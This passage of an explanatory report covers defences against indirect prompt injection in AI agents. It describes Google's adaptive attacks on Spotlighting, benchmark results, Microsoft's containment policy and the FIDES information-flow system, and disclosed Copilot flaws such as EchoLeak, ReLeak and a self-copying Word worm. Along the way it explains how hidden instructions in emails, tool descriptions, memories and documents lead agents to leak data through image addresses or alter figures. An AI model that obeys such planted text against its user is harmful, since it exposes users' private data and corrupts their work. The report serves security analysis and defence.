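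Google used three automated methods to write the instructions. In actor-critic, one component proposes changes and another scores them. Beam search adds apparently random tokens, and TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) has a language model write variations and discard the weak ones. Google developed the non-adaptive attacks on an undefended model and the adaptive attacks on a model that already had Spotlighting in place.

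| Attack method | No defence | Spotlighting, attack not adapted | Spotlighting, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-critic | 96.8% | 18.0% | 82.4% |
| Beam search | 98.6% | 13.0% | 64.8% |
| TAP | 100% | 75.2% | 82.2% |

Each figure is the success rate of the best attack text the method found, measured on conversations the method had not used. A developer who ran only the first two methods without adaptation would have concluded that Spotlighting stopped more than 80% of attacks. After the attacks were adapted, it stopped 18 to 35% of them. Adaptation was also inexpensive. TAP needed 1,080 queries to the model, and Google estimated that a highly successful attack on the undefended model cost less than $10.

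Across eight defences and three methods, the adapted attack did at least as well as the original in 16 of 24 cases and worse in the other eight. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences make it hard for an automated search to measure its progress towards a good attack, even though one exists.

This was a fair test of one of Spotlighting's stronger forms, because Google inserted a special token throughout the untrusted text, much as datamarking does, instead of using delimiters. In earlier experiments on Gemini 1.5 Flash, where the attacks were not adapted to the defense, this version had cut the success rates of all three attack methods to 3% or less. That protection evidently did not carry over to the next generation of the model.

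Hines and colleagues thought that the technique worked because the markers indicated the text's source to the model. Shi and colleagues at Google found instead that the markers worked mainly by breaking the attacker's words into unfamiliar tokens, which made the instructions harder for the model to recognise. If so, an attacker can look for wording that survives being broken up. Shi and colleagues also expected the defence to be weaker in Chinese and Japanese, where a single character can carry the meaning of a whole word. They did not test base64 encoding, the form of the technique that Microsoft now offers as a product setting.

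### Other tests in 2025 and 2026

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) reported a result similar to Google's in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They tested 12 published defences, including Spotlighting, and none withstood attackers who adapted to it.

Delimiters have done poorly even without an adaptive attacker. *AgentShield* (2026) tested the version of Spotlighting built into AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks for AI agents. This version puts delimiters around whatever a tool returns. On three of four models, it either didn't help or made attacks more successful. One of the models, GPT-5 mini, resisted every attack with or without the defence. The contest attacks succeeded on GPT-5 mini almost half the time, so its perfect score probably owed a good deal to a weak test, though the two experiments also used different tasks, which may explain some of the gap.

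In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) automated the kind of trial and error that the human entrants had used. Their program uses a language model to review which attacks have worked, suggest why the others failed and write a new one. It runs only six rounds of revisions. Its only feedback is whether an attack succeeds, and it has no information about which defence is in place, so it has less information than the entrants in Microsoft's contest had.

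PIGuard, a classifier that does much the same job as Prompt Shields, blocked all of AgentDojo's standard attacks on GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of this modest attacker's revised attacks got through. Ma and colleagues did not test Prompt Shields itself. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the standard attacks succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any defence tested on that model would have appeared to work.

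The attacks' success depended heavily on how the user worded the request. Ma and colleagues compared requests that specify everything, such as changing an address to one given in full, with requests whose actions depend on outside text, such as doing everything on an online to-do list. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, the revised attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time on the first kind and 54.2% on the second. When the user has asked the agent to follow a list, an attacker can add an item that doesn't look like an attack, so a classifier that searches for suspicious instructions has little to detect. This is a problem for companies that sell agents, because customers buy them largely to avoid spelling out every step.

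The defences that held up best restricted what the agent could do instead of trying to recognise attacks. Some tracked where each piece of information came from and blocked untrusted text from determining a sensitive action. These restrictions also meant that agents completed fewer ordinary tasks. CaMeL, the most effective of the ten defences overall, reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models.

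## Containment in Microsoft's products and Copilot's record, 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles reports of flaws in the company's products, explained how Microsoft protects its own assistants from indirect prompt injection. The approach depends on containing the injections that succeed and, Microsoft wrote, "does not rely on our ability to block all prompt injections". In 2026, however, researchers found several ways to get private data out of Copilot, often through a route that Microsoft had meant to close. A flaw in Copilot for Word was harder to contain because the harm was in the document the user had asked for.

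### Three ways to limit the damage

Microsoft compares this policy to its protections against memory bugs such as buffer overflows. One protection, the stack canary, places a secret value next to sensitive memory. An overflow usually overwrites that value on its way to the sensitive memory, and the program shuts down before the attacker can take control, even though the bug is still there.

Microsoft wants deterministic defenses behind its probabilistic ones, Prompt Shields and Spotlighting. For example, if an email program never loads images from outside sites, no wording in an email can make it do so. That guarantee covers only images, and an attacker may find another way to get data out.

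The July 2025 policy describes three means of containment. The first is to narrow the assistant's access to data, since an attacker can reach whatever Copilot can reach for the user. Administrators can label files as sensitive and stop Copilot from summarising them. The drawbacks are that Copilot cannot help with those files and that somebody has to label them correctly.

The second is to block the routes by which data could leave. An injection might make the model put an image in its reply, with private data in the image's web address. When the user's browser fetches the image, it sends that address to the attacker's server without the user clicking anything. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a flaw of this kind, Microsoft blocked the technique in software and took similar steps against certain untrusted links. Blocks like these can also stop legitimate images and links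 from working, and engineers have to find every route, including subtle ones. For example, if an outsider can see whether the assistant has used a certain tool, an injection can leak the answer to a yes-or-no question by making the assistant use the tool only if the answer is yes.

The third is to ask the user. Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to send it. Microsoft accepts that approvals make a product less convenient. Costa, Köpf and colleagues, all at Microsoft, also point out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) that people tire of frequent approval requests and that attackers can trick users into saying yes.

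In its guidance, Microsoft tells customers to assume that indirect prompt injection will happen. It also lists the drawbacks of using many layers of defense together, which take staff and money to maintain, can slow the product down and sometimes block legitimate actions.

### When an injection counts as a vulnerability

Microsoft judges prompt injections, like jailbreaks, by their consequences. It treats an injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as leaking data or causing an action the user did not intend. Influencing the model's output is not enough, because developers give a model text for that purpose. The Copilot bounty programme, which pays researchers $100 to $30,000 for reporting flaws, also requires them to demonstrate a security impact.

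Some researchers think Microsoft's rule is too narrow. TecnetOne reports that Microsoft rejected John Russell's reports because the effects stayed within the user's own session and gave no unauthorised access to data. Russell considers any manipulation beyond an assistant's intended limits a security concern. The rule is a sensible way to decide what to fix first, but an injection that is harmless today may become serious if the assistant gains a new tool or somebody finds a way to get data out.

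People can also disagree about how severe a flaw's impact is. In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a Copilot flaw that let an attacker steal emails, security codes and files if the victim clicked once. According to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026), Varonis called the flaw critical, while Microsoft scored it 6.5 out of 10, partly because the victim had to click. The US National Vulnerability Database judged that no click was necessary and scored it 7.5. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by then.

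### How FIDES contains an injection

Costa and colleagues, including Mark Russinovich, built FIDES to give agents a deterministic defence. It uses information-flow control, which labels data by source and sensitivity and uses those labels to block disallowed actions.

Each piece of data has two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result takes the stricter labels, so anything mixed with untrusted text becomes untrusted. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

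Costa and colleagues give two basic rules. An agent may take a consequential action, such as sending an email, only if the decision rests entirely on trusted data. It may send information only to people who are allowed to read it. The first rule works like this in one of their examples:

1. A user asks the assistant to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. FIDES labels the request trusted.
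2. The assistant opens the emails. FIDES labels their contents untrusted, since an outsider could have written them.
3. One email contains a hidden instruction to send a private message to an outsider. Once the model has read it, FIDES labels everything the model produces untrusted.
4. The model falls for the instruction and asks to use the email-sending tool.
5. Before running the tool, ordinary program code checks the label. Sending email requires a trusted decision and this one is untrusted, so the code refuses.

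Even the most persuasive wording would have produced the same result, because the check does not depend on how the model interprets the email.

This simple version also blocks the manager's summary, because the model has read the same untrusted emails. FIDES avoids this by storing the emails in a variable, a named container that the main model can pass on without seeing its contents. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and puts a summary in another variable. The main model then issues a call to send that variable to the manager. FIDES allows the call because the main model chose the action and the recipient without reading any untrusted text.

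An attacker can still spoil the summary, for example by getting the second model to leave it empty. A stricter rule could require the message itself to be trusted, but then the agent could not send summaries of outside emails.

Sometimes the main model needs information from an email, such as whether it proposes a meeting. FIDES can limit the second model's answer to yes or no and show the main model only that answer. An attacker might cause a wrong answer but could not fit a new instruction into it.

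### The guarantee and its price

FIDES can guarantee explicit secrecy, meaning that private data does not flow directly to anyone who isn't allowed to read it. The guarantee does not cover what an observer might infer from the agent's choices, such as the order in which it uses its tools. To prevent such inferences, FIDES would have to forbid almost every outwardly visible action after the agent had read anything private. The guarantee also depends on correct labels.

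Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks. Injections succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent without policy checks, 21 times against FIDES with its checks turned off, and never with them on. AgentDojo's automatic scoring had counted three successes against the full system, but the researchers reclassified them after inspection. They did not count attacks that changed some text without redirecting the agent or breaching confidentiality, so the score of zero does not rule out misleading summaries.

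The labels in this test were also unusually good, because the researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company has to work out for itself where attacks might come from. *A2M* (2026) tested similar restrictions, though not FIDES itself, on the model GLM-4.6. They greatly reduced the harm, but 11 to 23% of attacks in three categories still succeeded.

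The checks cost a good deal of usefulness. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

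Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than an ordinary agent under the same checks. A customer deciding whether to turn the protection on would compare it with the unprotected agent. Average completion across the four types was 84% for the unprotected agent and 50% with the protection on.

A better model recovered some of the loss: with OpenAI's o1, which made better use of the variables, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Other failures are by design, because many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES exists to prevent. Ma and colleagues likewise found that agents were easiest to attack when outside text determined their actions.

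### Checks on tools and memory in 2026

In January 2026 Microsoft described a check for agents that companies build with Copilot Studio. Before an agent uses a tool or searches its stored documents, Copilot Studio sends the details to Microsoft Defender, which allows or blocks the action. In Microsoft's example, an agent processes invoices that arrive by email. A malicious invoice contains instructions to search for unrelated confidential information and send the results to the attacker. Defender blocks the search before it runs and records the attempt for administrators.

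This check covers every planned action, but it does not provide the kind of guarantee that FIDES does, because Defender has to assess an action's intent and destination and could get them wrong. Microsoft's three examples all end with a blocked attack and do not show how often Defender makes mistakes.

Memory needs separate protection because Copilot can carry information from one conversation to the next. Microsoft describes a hypothetical attack in which a shared document contains hidden instructions. Days later, an unrelated message triggers them, and the assistant stores the attacker's content in its memory. From then on, the attacker receives updates to the user's schedule.

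To prevent this, Microsoft uses classifiers to remove suspected injections before Copilot stores anything. Another check compares an explicit request to save a memory with what the user wanted, and an audit log records changes. Microsoft's design principles include "enforce boundaries outside the model", so deterministic systems control access to memories. These systems can keep one customer's memories separate from another's, but Copilot still relies partly on classifiers to decide what to store, and they can miss an attack.

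Attempts to manipulate memory are already common. Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies that tried to make assistants remember a company as a trusted source or recommend it first. The companies hid these prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. The prompts were meant to promote the companies, so blocking data exfiltration would not stop them.

In June 2026 Microsoft published guidance on agents that take actions through outside tools. A model learns how to use each tool by reading its description, and whoever maintains the tool can add malicious instructions there. In Microsoft's example, a finance agent follows such instructions and sends details of 30 unpaid invoices to an outside service, which the agent's company had approved for checking bank details, and the agent has permission for every step.

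Microsoft therefore recommends "least agency" as well as least privilege. It advises companies to turn on only the tools an agent needs, require human approval for high-impact actions, and review changes to a tool's description as carefully as changes to a system prompt. FIDES's rule about trusted decisions would miss this attack, because FIDES assumes nobody has tampered with the tool descriptions. Its confidentiality rule could still stop the invoices from leaving if the company had labelled them internal.

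### EchoLeak and ReLeak

The security firm Aim Labs disclosed a Copilot flaw called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) on 11 June 2025, a month before Microsoft published its policy. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported that an attacker could send one email and extract any data Copilot had gathered to answer the user, without the user clicking anything. The Next Web reported a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

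*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how several layers failed. The injection classifier missed the email, which is the failure Microsoft tells designers to expect. The containment behind it also failed, because a filter meant to remove outside links missed some, images loaded automatically, and a Microsoft Teams service on the list of permitted addresses could pass the data on.

CyberInsider reported that Aim Labs found EchoLeak through its own research and told Microsoft before publishing. The finding is therefore evidence that an attacker could have stolen data, but not that anyone did. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers by June 2025, according to Servtep's *M365 Copilot Zero-Click Prompt Injection (EchoLeak)*.

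On 3 December 2026 Cato AI Labs disclosed three similar attacks, which *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents as a sequel to EchoLeak. The malicious email could sit unread until Copilot retrieved it while handling an ordinary request. Copilot then leaked confidential information through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) adds that a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, did not block outgoing traffic, contrary to its documentation. Microsoft fixed the three flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November.

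Cato's researchers built the ReLeak attacks to look for weaknesses, as Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) explains. The TechRadar headline on Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) calls ReLeak a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims", which wrongly suggests that criminals were using it. Cato knows of no affected customers, according to Faisal's *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (2026), but its researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

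The details support that criticism. In EchoLeak, data left through an image request that a Microsoft Teams service relayed. In one of the ReLeak attacks, it left through an image request that passed through Bing, another Microsoft service. The July 2025 policy had used image requests as its main example of a route to block, so both cases are failures to apply containment fully. If Copilot had been unable to load an image from an address containing private data, neither route would have worked, however the attacker had worded the email.

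Copilot has so many features that finding every route is difficult, and a system like FIDES would help only if it checked every route. The version that Costa and colleagues tested checks tool calls but treats replies to the user as harmless, so it would have missed an image in a reply. They note that developers can apply the same rules to replies.

Some of the other failures were in ordinary web software. SearchLeak combined a prompt injection with two kinds of web flaw that security teams already know how to prevent. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that in August 2026 Varonis also disclosed CoSnitch, which used malicious links and planted memories to make Copilot leak data, and that Microsoft has since fixed it.

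### The self-copying Word document

Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, found a flaw in Copilot for Word that an attacker can exploit without sending data anywhere. The attacker hides instructions in a document that somebody later gives Copilot as source material. Copilot may treat the instructions as part of the user's request and change the new document, such as by halving the figures in a financial report. It may also copy the hidden instructions into the new document, which can then affect the next one. Willison (2026) calls this a fully self-replicating worm.

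Måløy reported the flaw to Microsoft in March 2026 and published it on 28 July. According to *Context Collapse, Part 3* (Måløy, 2026), the two sides had planned to wait 90 days but extended the period twice, to 144 days. Microsoft introduced two fixes in that time, one of them a model upgrade, but Måløy could still reproduce the attack, according to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure*, also reported at the end of July that the underlying flaw remained open.

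According to Gridinsoft's *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents*, the fixes made the original attack harder, and there was no public evidence of attacks on real organisations. Måløy's demonstration did not show that opening or sharing an infected document was enough to trigger the instructions.

Microsoft's three means of containment do little against the altered figures. Copilot needs permission to read the source and write the report. No data has to leave the company, so Microsoft would still face this problem if it had closed every exfiltration route. The user can review the report before sending it but may not notice that a number is wrong. FIDES would not necessarily help, because it allows untrusted text to affect a document's contents as long as the agent's actions follow the rules.

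The copying should be easier to contain, because software outside the model could remove invisible text from every finished document. Until a product does this reliably, Gridinsoft advises users to treat documents from outside as untrusted and to check what Copilot produces before using it as a source for the next task. That would interrupt the spread, but users would have to do some of the reading they had hoped to leave to Copilot.
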